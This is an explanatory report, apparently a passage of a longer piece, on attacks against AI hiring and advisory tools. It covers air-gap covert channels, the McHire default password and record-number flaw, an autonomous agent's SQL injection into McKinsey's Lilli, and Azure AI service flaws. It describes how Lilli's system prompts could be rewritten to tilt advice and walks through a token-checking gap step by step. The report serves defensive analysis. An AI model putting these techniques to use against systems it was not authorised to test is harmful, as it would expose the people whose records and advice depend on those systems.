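Researchers have also studied whether an infected computer could leak data without any drive, through a covert channel. Malware varies something physical about the machine, such as its noise or radio emissions, and a nearby receiver turns the variations back into ones and zeros. Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University in Israel has built many of these channels. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) lists some that use fan noise, changes in air temperature, and a blinking disk light that a drone films through a window. Guri's team also got data out of a computer inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure meant to block radio signals.

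Most of these channels are slow and short-range. In *Fansmitter* (2016), Guri and colleagues varied the speed of a PC's cooling fans and recorded the sound with a phone up to eight metres away, at up to 900 bits per hour. In *RAMBO* (2024), Guri used patterns of memory activity to send radio signals to a receiver a few metres away, at up to 1,000 bits per second. In *SmartAttack* (2025), Guri sent ultrasound from a computer's speakers to a smartwatch more than six metres away, at up to 50 bits per second.

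To find out how long a theft would take, divide the size of the data in bits by the speed of the channel. A 10-gigabyte AI model is 80 billion bits, so at 1,000 bits per second it takes 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years. The middle row of this table assumes 3,000 characters per résumé:

| What the attacker wants | Radio, 1,000 bits per second | Ultrasound, 50 bits per second | Fan noise, 900 bits per hour |
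|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | A quarter of a second | 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| The text of 200 résumés | 80 minutes | 27 hours | 222 days |
| A 10-gigabyte model | 2.5 years | 51 years | About 10,000 years |

A covert channel is therefore a real threat to keys and passwords. An attacker who already has a copy of an encrypted archive, for example, might need only the key. But a covert channel is a poor way to steal a model, and a pocket-sized USB drive that can carry 10 gigabytes would work far better.

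In all of these experiments, the researchers had already put their malware on the isolated computer. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a newer technique that leaks data through USB power controls and changes in phone charging. It also targets PCs that are already compromised. A real attacker would have to get malware onto the isolated computer, as Stuxnet's makers did, and then get a receiver within range. ESET found no publicly documented attack that had used a covert channel of this kind. It advises dealing with USB drives first, which seems right for almost everyone.

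### What the gap costs an attacker

Someone with a stolen password to a hosted hiring tool can send it a request from another continent, read the answer and try again a second later. An air gap prevents this rapid trial and error. GoldenJackal had to wait for an employee's next trip with a USB drive, and Stuxnet's makers had to plan the attack in advance.

Attacking an air-gapped system takes considerably more resources. Symantec guessed that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner thinks the testing must have involved working centrifuges and real uranium gas. Espionage tools take fewer resources to build, but ESET wrote in 2024 that only advanced persistent threat groups (skilled teams that usually work for a state) had ever developed frameworks for attacking air-gapped networks. A criminal who wants to sell applicants' records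 has easier targets online.

Langner is scathing about people who recommend air gaps as the answer to Stuxnet, since the attack showed how to get past one. Langner also warns that imitators would not need a state's budget. More than half of Stuxnet's development cost, by Langner's estimate, went into hiding the attack, and an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered could skip that. Langner still calls separating networks "a good thing per se", but not enough on its own. A patient state can cross an air gap, but it has to work much harder and may have to wait months for an opportunity.

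Defenders can make an air gap even harder to cross. In a press release on its 2021 study, ESET recommended removing or disabling USB ports, cleaning every drive before it enters the isolated network, and blocking programs from running off a drive. Cleaning the drives might have caught the Japanese infection in March 2024 instead of eleven months later.

An offline hiring tool would need at least one open port so that staff could load new résumés from a drive. If the tool printed its rankings on paper and the drive stayed with it, malware might still get in with the résumés, but the drive could not carry the archive back to an online PC.

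## McHire: a hiring tool opened by a default password

A restaurant chain's hiring tool is very unlike an air-gapped system because it has to accept messages from strangers all day. On McHire, people apply for jobs at McDonald's restaurants by chatting with Olivia, a chatbot from the company Paradox.ai. Paradox (2019) announced its launch with McDonald's in September 2019. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees, who own and run their restaurants independently, reportedly use McHire. Tom's Hardware's *McDonald's McHire bot exposed personal information of 64M people* traces that figure to a Paradox blog post whose section on McDonald's has since disappeared.

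Olivia asks for contact details and the shifts an applicant can work, then sends the applicant to a personality test. The test shows phrases such as "enjoys overtime", and the applicant picks "Me" or "Not Me". McHire's *The hiring software built for you* lists these tests as an add-on, so some restaurants may not use them. A person at the restaurant then reviews the application. Workday (2025), the personnel-software company that bought Paradox that year, says Olivia can also screen for minimum qualifications and schedule interviews. Employers use Olivia to hire faster. Chipotle, another Paradox customer, says its hiring time fell from 12 days to 4.

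### The login and the record number

In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry saw complaints on Reddit that the chatbot Olivia was giving nonsensical answers. The AI Incident Database links their later discovery to a thread in which an applicant was trying to apply to two restaurants, and The Daily Dot's *Making me go insane* describes the chatbot repeatedly going in circles. The researchers decided to spend a few hours looking for security flaws.

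In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, Carroll and Curry (2025) describe starting with the chatbot, Olivia. They applied for a job and tried prompt injection, which means typing text that a language model may treat as new instructions. It failed, apparently because Olivia could choose only from preset replies. They then found two flaws, both in the ordinary web software around the chatbot.

The first was on the sign-in page for restaurant owners. The page directed owners to McDonald's single sign-on, which gives staff one centrally managed login for many services, but it also had a smaller link for "Paradox team members". The researchers followed that link, entered 123456 as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. Its only employees were Paradox staff, so the password alone had not yet given the researchers any real applicant's data.

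To see how the employer's side worked, they applied for one of the test restaurant's job postings and opened the application. Their browser fetched it from an API by its number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number slightly, the API returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant. It had evidently not checked whether a test restaurant's administrator was allowed to see that record.

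Programmers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning from two US agencies and an Australian one, says such flaws are common and attackers can find and exploit them with automated tools. One such flaw exposed more than 800 million files at a US financial company in 2019. The wider category, broken access control, still tops the list of web application risks from OWASP (2025), a community of software security specialists. On average, 3.73% of the applications in its data had at least one weakness of this kind.

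Automation makes the flaw serious in a large archive. At 100 requests a second, a simple script could have tried every number up to 64 million in about a week, unless Paradox had noticed or limited the rate. The agencies mainly recommend checking permission on every request for sensitive data. They also recommend long random identifiers, so that nobody can find the next record by counting, but warn developers not to rely on them for security.

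### What the 64 million figure counts

The researchers wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. They took that figure from the number on their own test application and never counted the records. If Paradox numbered its records from one without gaps, it had about 64 million records. The number of people must be lower, because someone who applies to two restaurants can create two records. Abrams (2025) corrected the headline of *'123456' password exposed chats for 64 million McDonald’s job chatbot applications* for this reason. High staff turnover probably adds to the repeats, because people who change restaurant jobs often may well apply to the same chain more than once. Turnover at Chipotle reached almost 200% in 2021 (Fortune, 2026).

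The vendor, Paradox, disputes the figure on other grounds, writing in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records were not tied to a candidate and contained no personal information. The researchers opened only seven records, five of which held names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection). Seven records are too few to test Paradox's claim about the rest. So 64 million is best read as a rough upper limit, and nobody outside the company knows how many people's details were accessible.

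Paradox also stressed that the system held chat interactions, "NOT job applications", but people apply for jobs on McHire through the chat. Carroll and Curry report that the API returned home addresses, every answer candidates had submitted in forms, and a token (a digital pass) for logging in to the applicant's side of the site as that person. Paradox said the flaw did not expose Social Security numbers, but a criminal who has someone's phone number and knows they have just applied for a job can still pose convincingly as a recruiter and ask for bank details.

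There is no evidence that a criminal did any of this. Paradox said its records showed that only the researchers had entered the test account, which had otherwise been idle since 2019. But the researchers pointed out that anyone with a McHire account could have used the second flaw, so the test account's login history can't rule out misuse through another account. Fox News reported that Paradox's investigation found no sign of large-scale copying, but did not describe what the company had checked.

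### An account nobody removed

Carroll and Curry could not find a public address for reporting security problems at Paradox, so they e-mailed people there more or less at random. They notified both companies at 5:46 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June. McDonald's replied 38 minutes later, asking for technical details, and by 7:31 p.m. the login had stopped working. Paradox confirmed at 10:18 p.m. the next day that it had fixed both flaws. (Both companies say the repair itself took only hours.)

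The response was fast, but the test account had sat unused for at least five and a half years, and Paradox admitted that it should have shut the account down. The company had tightened its password rules during that time but had not applied them to this account. Its penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had also missed the flaw in the API.

Such passwords often survive because nobody is clearly responsible for changing them. In Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today*, Temi Adebambo, a security chief at Microsoft, explains that installers often keep a default password so that the whole team can get in, and expect the customer to change it at handover. The customer may assume that the installers have already changed it. CISA's *How Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) warned that hackers, including some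 linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, were using passwords such as "1234" to get into systems exposed to the internet.

McDonald's blamed its supplier, Paradox, for an "unacceptable vulnerability from a third-party provider", and Paradox accepted responsibility. Blaming Paradox seems mostly right, because the account belonged to Paradox and bypassed McDonald's single sign-on. Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted in the same magazine article, argues that McDonald's should still have demanded proof before launch that no default passwords remained.

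### Passwords stolen from Paradox's staff

Paradox presented the test account as an isolated problem, but a week later the journalist Brian Krebs published evidence of a wider one. Using data from services that track stolen passwords, Krebs on Security (2025) reports that malware infected the device of a Paradox developer in Vietnam at the end of June 2025 and captured hundreds of passwords, most of them weak or reused with small changes. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts serving Aramark, Lockheed Martin, Lowe's and Pepsi.

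Paradox replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked, and that most were on the developer's personal device only because of a transfer from an old computer's password manager. It also said it had required single sign-on with a second proof of identity since 2020. But the stolen data included the developer's password for that sign-on system, which ended in 202506 and so was probably recent. It also included a cookie, a small file that keeps a browser logged in, with an expiry date in December 2025. A thief can sometimes use a stolen cookie to skip both the password and the second proof, although a company can cancel it before it expires.

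Someone also appears to have offered remote access to the developer's device for sale. Similar malware had infected another Paradox employee's computer in Vietnam in late 2024. Krebs does not report that anyone used either theft to enter a client's system, so the thefts, like the test account, are evidence of an opportunity to break in, although in these cases criminals already had the passwords.

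In February 2019, Paradox announced that it had passed two demanding security audits. Krebs also asked how it had passed them, and the company answered that it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. The audits are weak evidence about McHire's security, because Paradox launched McHire seven months after the announcement.

### Many employers at one vendor

Paradox ran a separate instance, or copy, of its service for McDonald's and said the flaw affected no other client. The researchers found nothing that contradicts this. But within the McDonald's instance, restaurants with many different owners shared one numbered archive, and anyone with an account for a single test restaurant could read records from any part of it.

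The developer's stolen passwords also threatened the separation between clients. A vendor's staff need access to many customers' systems to maintain them, so one infected laptop can put several employers at risk. By August 2025, Paradox had handled more than 189 million AI-assisted conversations with candidates. Workday completed its purchase of Paradox that October, and Workday (2025) reports more than 11,000 customer organisations of its own. More employers now depend on the same company's security, although their records are not necessarily all in one database.

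Concentration can also improve security. When Paradox fixed the API, it protected every McDonald's restaurant on the system at once. If each franchisee had run a separate copy, each would have had to install the fix, and some would probably have taken months. A large vendor can also afford security specialists that a single restaurant can't.

No lawsuit or regulatory action over McHire seems to have followed by late 2026. The best-known cases against AI hiring companies that year concerned other complaints. Applicants sued the vendor Eightfold under consumer-reporting law (Fortune, 2026), and a court ruled that Workday must face a class action over alleged discrimination (ITPro, *The claims in the suit are false*). The closest parallel is a class action against a San Francisco company after thieves allegedly took its data through one of its suppliers (Mealey's, *AI Hiring Startup Hit With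 Data Breach Class Suit*, 2026).

McDonald's faced another alleged breach, though nothing links it to McHire. In August 2026 a seller on a criminal forum offered what they said were 1.7 million employee records, taken with stolen credentials from the company's account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. SC Media's *McDonald’s employee records allegedly stolen from Azure* (2026) reports that analysts judged a sample of 8,000 rows genuine but could not confirm the total or the age of the data.

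### What an offline McHire would look like

On the first of the four questions, anyone with a web browser could reach McHire's staff login. The password let the researchers in, and the missing permission check let them read other restaurants' records. They could also intervene in chats at the test restaurant, and the exposed tokens might have let them act as applicants. They did not show that they could alter Olivia's instructions. Other researchers could later do so with the consulting tool Lilli.

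If each restaurant had kept its applications on its own offline machine, there would have been no central archive to open, and a password guessed from outside would have been useless. But applicants would have had to bring in paper forms for a manager to type up, the kind of work restaurants buy McHire to avoid.

A connected server in each restaurant could take online applications, but every owner would then have to secure a login page. Franchisees get breached too. Law360's *Applebee's Franchisee Faces Slew Of Data Breach Suits* reports at least eight proposed class actions against the chain's largest franchisee over an April 2026 breach that exposed the records of tens of thousands of employees. Splitting up the data limits how much one intruder can take, but it may not make a break-in less likely.

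The split design suggested earlier, a public form with an isolated machine behind it, is more practical, but it works only if staff regularly move the records off the form. Fortune's *McDonald’s Canada Says Job Applicant Information Was Hacked* (2017) describes an attack on a careers website that compromised the details of about 95,000 people who had applied over three years. If applications arrived at a steady rate and staff had cleared the site every week, the attacker would have found about 600 applicants' details at any one time.

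However, Paradox could have stopped Carroll and Curry without an air gap. Deleting the old account would have kept them out that afternoon, and a permission check in the API would have protected the other restaurants' records even after they guessed the password.

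## Lilli: an advisory tool whose instructions could be rewritten

Unlike McHire, Lilli did not have to accept messages from strangers. The consulting firm McKinsey built it for its own staff of more than 40,000, who use it to search the firm's past research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. A consultant might ask it about a market or a possible acquisition, and the answer can influence McKinsey's advice to a client.

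McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change* describes a proof of concept that took one week in March 2023 and a first working version that took about five more weeks. Every employee had access by October. The firm used a ready-made language model hosted by a large cloud provider and trained five smaller models to interpret questions and make the answers more relevant. McKinsey later reported that 72% of the firm was active on Lilli and sent it more than 500,000 prompts a month.

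McKinsey's then technology chief told The Stack in early 2025 that Lilli searches the firm's documents for relevant passages, re-ranks them with a model from Cohere and filters them again. A language model then writes an answer from the best passages and cites the documents they came from. Lilli's system prompts controlled how it answered, how it cited sources and what it refused to do.

### Fifteen attempts at a search function

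On 28 February 2026, an AI agent run by the London security startup CodeWall broke into Lilli. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a program that sends web requests, and chooses its next step based on the results. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with a domain name and no credentials, and nobody guided it.

The agent found that anyone could read the documentation for Lilli's API. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where an API accepts particular kinds of request. Twenty-two of them required no login, and one of those saved users' searches in a database.

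Such databases take commands in a language called SQL. To save a search, Lilli's software had to write a command like "add a row and put this text in the column called *query*". If software pastes a user's text straight into a command, an attacker can enter text that changes what the command does. This attack is called SQL injection, and programmers have known about it since the 1990s. The standard defence is to send the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

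Lilli's software did this with the search text. But each request also carried field names, which label each piece of data, and the software pasted those into the command. D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that the standard defence doesn't work for table and column names. Developers have to protect those another way, for example by accepting only names on a fixed list.

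When the agent sent unusual field names, the database repeated them in its error messages. Each error revealed a little more about the command, and after fifteen attempts the database started returning real data. The agent then used an insecure direct object reference, the type of flaw that exposed applicants' records at McHire, to read individual employees' search histories. CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the live database within two hours. Paul Price, its founder, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in AI usage.

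Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. This is plausible, because most security tools test the values in a request, not the field names. The missing logins are harder to excuse, because at least one of the 22 endpoints broke two of McKinsey's own rules. McKinsey's *Information Security Program Overview* (2025) says that the firm denies access by default and requires a second proof of identity for applications that hold confidential data.

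### What the agent could reach

CodeWall published these totals:

| Type of record | Number reported |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, unencrypted | 46.5 million |
| Document passages that Lilli searches | 3.68 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 |

The message total is believable as the size of the archive. At 500,000 prompts a month, Lilli would have received about 16 million prompts between its launch and the break-in and sent as many replies, and usage was growing. But the agent almost certainly did not copy every message. Doing so would have meant downloading about 6,500 messages a second for two hours, and CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws.

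Whether the files were at risk is disputed. CodeWall describes a direct download address for each one, but the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall has not published a demonstration that would settle the question.

### Changing the advice without changing the code

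Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the chats. CodeWall says an intruder could have rewritten the prompts with one database command, sent in a single web request. Lilli would then have followed the new instructions for every consultant who used it, without any change to its software.

Developers often keep prompts in a database so that they can adjust them without releasing new software, but these adjustments may skip the review that a code change would get. An intruder could also edit the records that determine which documents Lilli retrieves, without changing any prompts. D'Angelo sees the break-in as an ordinary software failure with unusual consequences, because write access to the database can give an intruder control over the model's answers.

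In the invented scores for the hiring tool, the system prompt had an effort of 5 and a score of 0.20 because only an administrator was assumed to be able to reach it. If CodeWall is right, anyone on the internet could reach Lilli's prompts, so the effort falls to 1 and the score rises to 1.00. The damage value of 1 also looks too low for a file that can change every answer.

CodeWall does not say that it changed a prompt, and it has published no proof that it could have. Some write access is likely, since the endpoint was built to save searches. Whether an intruder could also have changed the prompts depends on the permissions of the search function's database account. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, notes that CodeWall gave no evidence of their limits. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the post before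 publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the claim about the prompts, which makes a basic error there less likely.

### A tilted risk assessment

Suppose a consultant is advising a manufacturer on whether to buy one of its suppliers, and asks Lilli to assess the risks. Under its approved prompt, Lilli rates each risk as low, medium or high and cites its sources. An intruder has added an instruction to treat this supplier's lawsuits as routine and rate its legal risk one level lower. Lilli therefore rates the legal risk "medium" instead of "high", but the documents it cites are genuine.

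The consultant probably wouldn't notice. A colleague who repeated the question would probably get the same rating, which would make it look more reliable. A lawyer who read the cited documents might disagree, but would probably assume the AI had made an ordinary mistake and correct the slide without reporting it. The client would see only the finished slides. User statistics wouldn't help much, because Lilli handles about 115,000 prompts a week and the new sentence might affect only a dozen of them.

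CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because it depends on what the organisation records. In this example, the usual records and checks would show the following:

| Record or check | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Code history | Nothing, because the code is the same |
| Login records | Nothing, because the endpoint needs no login |
| Web server log | Searches with strange field names, if the log keeps the contents of requests |
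| Database error log | A series of failed commands before the change |
| Database audit log | The search function's account changing a prompt, if auditing covers prompts |
| Comparison with an approved copy | The exact sentence that the intruder added |
| Regular test questions | A lower rating, but only if a question covers this supplier |

Comparing every live prompt with its approved version is the most useful of these checks, and it takes little effort. A program can do this every few minutes and alert someone if any differ. The approved copies have to be stored where the intruder cannot write, or the intruder could change both versions. The audit log needs the same protection.

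Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts. It also recommends that after any break-in, organisations ask whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its past answers. In this example, they would need to find every assessment of the supplier that Lilli wrote after the change. The saved chats would help if the intruder had not edited them too.

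Tighter permissions could have prevented the change. A search function needs to save searches, not edit prompts. If its database account had lacked permission to edit them, the database would have rejected the intruder's command even after a successful injection. This restriction would be in line with McKinsey's own policy that users should have only the minimum access they need.

### How well the evidence holds up

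CodeWall sells automated security testing, so it benefits from dramatic findings. Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee. In the Hacker News discussion *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, CodeWall's founder wrote that a language model had produced most of the post's factual content from the agent's findings. SC Media UK's *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* reports that the company launched officially in October, and cites the McKinsey break-in as a demonstration of its product.

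McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that Lilli had a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey investigated with an outside forensics firm and found "no evidence" that the researcher, or anyone else without permission, had seen clients' data or confidential information. The statement doesn't mention internal messages or say whether anyone changed a prompt. The value of the finding also depends on how complete Lilli's logs were, which McKinsey has not described.

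Kiledjian points out that both accounts could be true, because CodeWall describes what an intruder could have reached and McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been accessed. Later accounts blur this difference. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) says that the agent "accessed" more than 46.5 million messages, and Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) says that it "fully compromised" the platform. Most accounts go back to the same blog post, so their repetition of its claims adds little evidence. That post is the only report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412*.

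The evidence that an outsider could get in without a password is strong, because McKinsey confirmed the flaw and Kiledjian and D'Angelo find the method plausible. The claim that prompts could be rewritten is credible but depends on CodeWall's own account. There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw to alter advice or harm a client.

The two-hour figure also comes from CodeWall. Kiledjian doubts that the published details are enough to support it, since this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly, although the error messages may have sped it up. Even an attack that took two days and cost $200 would be cheap. The agent was also a little less independent than CodeWall suggests. CodeWall says the agent proposed McKinsey as a target, but Price told The Stack that he had first asked a model for high-profile organisations that published rules for reporting security flaws.

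CodeWall justifies the test by citing the rules of McKinsey's disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to probe designated systems. DHInsights says the test fell under that programme. Kiledjian found no confirmation that Lilli's live database was a designated system, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* also calls the point debatable.

### Similar flaws at other firms

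CodeWall next used its agent against McKinsey's two main rivals. CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* describes an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that ran database commands for anyone who sent them. The endpoint's database account could also write data, so an intruder could have skewed the firm's advice to clients by changing the pay and acquisition data behind it, without altering any prompt.

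At Bain, the agent found a working username and password within 18 minutes, in a file that the website sent to every visitor. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent then used SQL injection to gain read and write access to 11 databases. The agent could read the AI's system prompt, but CodeWall does not claim that the agent could change it.

The prompt claim has better support from outside CodeWall. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe how they examined another large organisation's AI assistant by hand after reading about Lilli. They sent it a malformed request, and it returned an error page containing the administrator's password, which let them read every conversation and change the assistant's configuration. They do not name the organisation, but their account shows that Lilli was probably not the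 only assistant whose instructions an intruder could change through ordinary web flaws.

### Would an internal network have been enough?

Anyone on the internet could reach Lilli's unprotected endpoints without logging in, and the agent got in through them using SQL injection. It could read at least some live data and, according to CodeWall, change anything in the database. An offline version would have stopped the agent, which needed fifteen rounds of trial and error. At GoldenJackal's likely pace of one answer per weekly USB trip, those rounds would have taken about fifteen weeks, and they could have started only after someone had carried malware inside.

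An air gap would have made Lilli much less useful. Consultants travel constantly and work at clients' offices, so they would have had to go to a McKinsey office to use an isolated terminal. The firm would also have had to run all the models on its own hardware instead of using a cloud provider's.

A simpler option was to make Lilli reachable only from McKinsey's internal network. Travelling staff could have connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that checks who is connecting. Lilli could still have sent requests to its cloud-hosted models. An anonymous Hacker News commenter who claimed inside knowledge said Lilli had once worked this way, with a VPN and single sign-on, but nobody has confirmed this.

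That would probably have stopped CodeWall's agent, which had no credentials and so could not have sent any requests to the search function. But the flaw in the search function would have remained, and a dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's infected laptop, could still have exploited it from inside. With tens of thousands of users, McKinsey would have had to assume that this would happen eventually, so it would still have needed to stop the search function's account from changing prompts.

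## Flaws in the shared provider: Microsoft's Azure AI services in 2026

The flaws in McHire and Lilli each affected one product. But most hosted tools run on another company's cloud, and a flaw in that cloud can expose customers who made no mistake themselves. Microsoft's Azure cloud had several such flaws in 2026. Researchers reported most of them before any known abuse, but in November attackers exploited one before researchers had reported it.

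### How one machine serves many customers

Cloud computing is cheap partly because customers share hardware, an arrangement known as multi-tenancy. A provider can divide one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor controls which memory each virtual machine can use and how much processor time it gets. Containers are a lighter alternative. Those on the same machine share the core of one operating system, which gives each container its own view of files, programs and network connections. Containers start faster and cost less than virtual machines, but a flaw in the shared core or a careless setting can let a program in one container reach the others.

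Neither barrier helps much when many customers use the same running program, as they often do with hosted AI services. Separation then depends on identity checks. When a recruiter signs in, an identity service issues a token, a signed digital pass that identifies the recruiter, their organisation and the service it is for. The AI service has to verify the signature and then check whether a recruiter from that organisation may see the requested record. McHire did not check whether users at one restaurant were allowed to see another restaurant's records. If a cloud provider skips this check, it may expose one company's records to users at another.

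Tenants of AI services also share the model itself. Zhou and colleagues describe model servers that process text from several tenants in one batch and reuse stored work when two prompts begin the same way. This saves money, but one tenant's requests can affect how fast another tenant gets an answer.

Providers and customers divide the security work under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The split depends on what the customer rents:

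| Task | Rented virtual machine | Hosted AI service | Own offline system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the building, hardware and hypervisor | Provider | Provider | Customer |
| Patching the operating system and model software | Customer | Provider | Customer |
| Keeping tenants apart | Provider | Provider | No other tenants |
| Managing accounts, permissions and stored passwords | Customer | Customer | Customer |

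The last row is the same everywhere because a provider can't know whether a former employee's account should still work. Customers can't easily check the provider's share of the work because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, the API is their only view of what the service is doing.

In 2024 the cloud security company Wiz broke through the barriers between customers at three AI providers, each time starting as an ordinary customer. At Hugging Face, Wiz's researchers uploaded a model that ran their code when the service loaded it, then obtained credentials that could have given them access to other customers' private models. At Replicate, which runs models for other companies, they reached a shared queue of requests and could have changed the results that other customers received. At SAP AI Core, they started with an ordinary training job and gained administrator control of the shared cluster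 and access to customers' cloud credentials. All three companies fixed the flaws.

Wiz had to run its own code alongside other customers' code and then break out of its container. The Azure flaws were easier to exploit because they usually lay in an identity or permission check.

### Listening to another company's agent

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent is an AI agent for keeping software on Azure running. Microsoft says it can automate incident response from triage to resolution, and any operation that staff could perform with Azure's command-line tool. It can work on databases, storage and networks, so its conversations may contain a lot of detail about how a company's systems are connected.

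Yanir Tsarimi, of the security company Enclave AI, found that outsiders could eavesdrop on the agent's activity. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 2 April 2026 as CVE-2026-32173, its number in a public catalogue of known flaws. GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2026-32173* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, credits Tsarimi and gives the cause as improper authentication in the agent's "SignalR Hub", the component that streams its activity to the customer's screen.

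Microsoft gave little detail beyond that. Spcnet.it's *CVE-2026-32173* (2026), an Italian blog's account of Enclave's findings, describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker signs in with any account from Microsoft's identity service. A free account at an unrelated organisation is enough, because Microsoft had configured the hub to accept tokens from every tenant.
2. The attacker works out the web address of the victim's agent, which follows a predictable pattern.
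3. The attacker connects to the hub and presents a token. The hub checks that the token is genuine and intended for this service, but not which organisation its holder comes from.
4. The hub sends every event to everyone connected. The attacker receives users' prompts, the model's reasoning, each command the agent runs and the output of that command.

The whole attack took about 15 lines of Python, according to PointGuard AI's *A Token Gap Let Outsiders Eavesdrop on Azure’s SRE Agent*. In Enclave's test, the output of one routine operation included deployment credentials for live web applications. Developers use these credentials to publish code, so an eavesdropper might have been able to alter the applications.

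Microsoft scored the flaw at 8.6 out of 10. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it leaves out whatever a thief might do next with stolen credentials. It is higher because the damage spread beyond the flawed component. An otherwise identical flaw whose damage stayed inside that component would have scored 7.5.

Neither Microsoft nor CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded any exploitation. CISA's assessment appears in the official catalogue entry, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). These findings are only moderately reassuring because, as Spcnet.it reports, an eavesdropper left no trace on the victim's side, so customers could not check for themselves. Microsoft may have had useful connection records, but it did not state in its advisory what it examined.

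MITRE's entry also shows that Microsoft reserved the catalogue number on 10 March, the date Spcnet.it gives for the agent's general release. Microsoft therefore probably knew about the flaw by then, although companies sometimes reserve numbers in batches. Enclave advised organisations that had used the preview version to treat that period as potentially compromised and to review any credentials that had passed through the agent.

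An offline SRE Agent would have been safe from this attack, but it could not have done its job of operating cloud services. A company that runs its own servers could keep a similar agent inside its own network, where a stranger could not use a Microsoft account to reach it.

### Scores of ten

Azure AI Foundry is a platform on which companies build, run and manage AI applications and agents. A hiring tool's vendor might use it without any recruiter knowing. On 17 September 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Foundry with the maximum severity score of 10.0. *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a critical function had no authentication, so an outsider could use the network to gain privileges. (The Hacker News is a security news site, separate from the Hacker News forum where people discussed Lilli.)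 The researcher Rémy Marot had reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

In its description, Microsoft does not identify the function or explain what an attacker could have done with it. A score of 10.0 means an outsider could have caused serious damage beyond the flawed component, but it doesn't show whether, for example, an attacker could have rewritten a customer's system prompts or copied a customer's documents.

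An earlier Foundry flaw, in April, also scored 10.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32213* (2026), from the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to improper authorization. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-70352* (2026) describes another 10.0 flaw, in Azure AI Language in September, which also was unexploited and left a critical function without authentication. Two other flaws required some existing access and scored 9.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45499* (2026) describes one in Azure OpenAI in July, which let an attacker make the service's servers send requests on their behalf. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) describes the other, a second flaw in SRE Agent in August, caused by a missing permission check.

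Most of these flaws are ordinary access-control mistakes, like the ones at McHire and McKinsey, and none of the descriptions involves tricking a language model. The number of flaws is hard to interpret because Microsoft publishes notices even for cloud flaws that it has already fixed and that require no action from customers. Microsoft explains in the SRE Agent advisory that it does this for transparency. A provider that didn't disclose such flaws would look safer than Azure even if it wasn't.

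The ratings can also vary between databases. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-35435*, which covers a flaw in agents that companies publish from Foundry to Microsoft 365, gives a score of 8.6, while other databases give 10. Microsoft had seen no exploitation of that flaw either, but marked it "Exploitation More Likely".

### The gateway that attackers did exploit

Azure API Management is a general gateway rather than an AI product. It sits in front of an organisation's APIs, checks who is calling and passes each request to the right system, such as a payroll database or a language model. It often has to hold credentials for those systems in order to call them (Zorz, 2026, *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets*).

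On 17 November 2026, the Norwegian energy company Equinor detected an attack, which it fully contained on 20 November. On 18 November, the electricity producer Skagerak Energi disclosed another attack. *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Norway's National Security Authority (NSM) linked both attacks to a flaw in API Management. The attack on Equinor disrupted some internal services, but oil and gas production continued normally, and neither company found any sign of stolen data. Digi.no's *NSM* (2026) reports that the attack on Equinor was aimed at the Microsoft service. Equinor did not think the attackers had singled it out.

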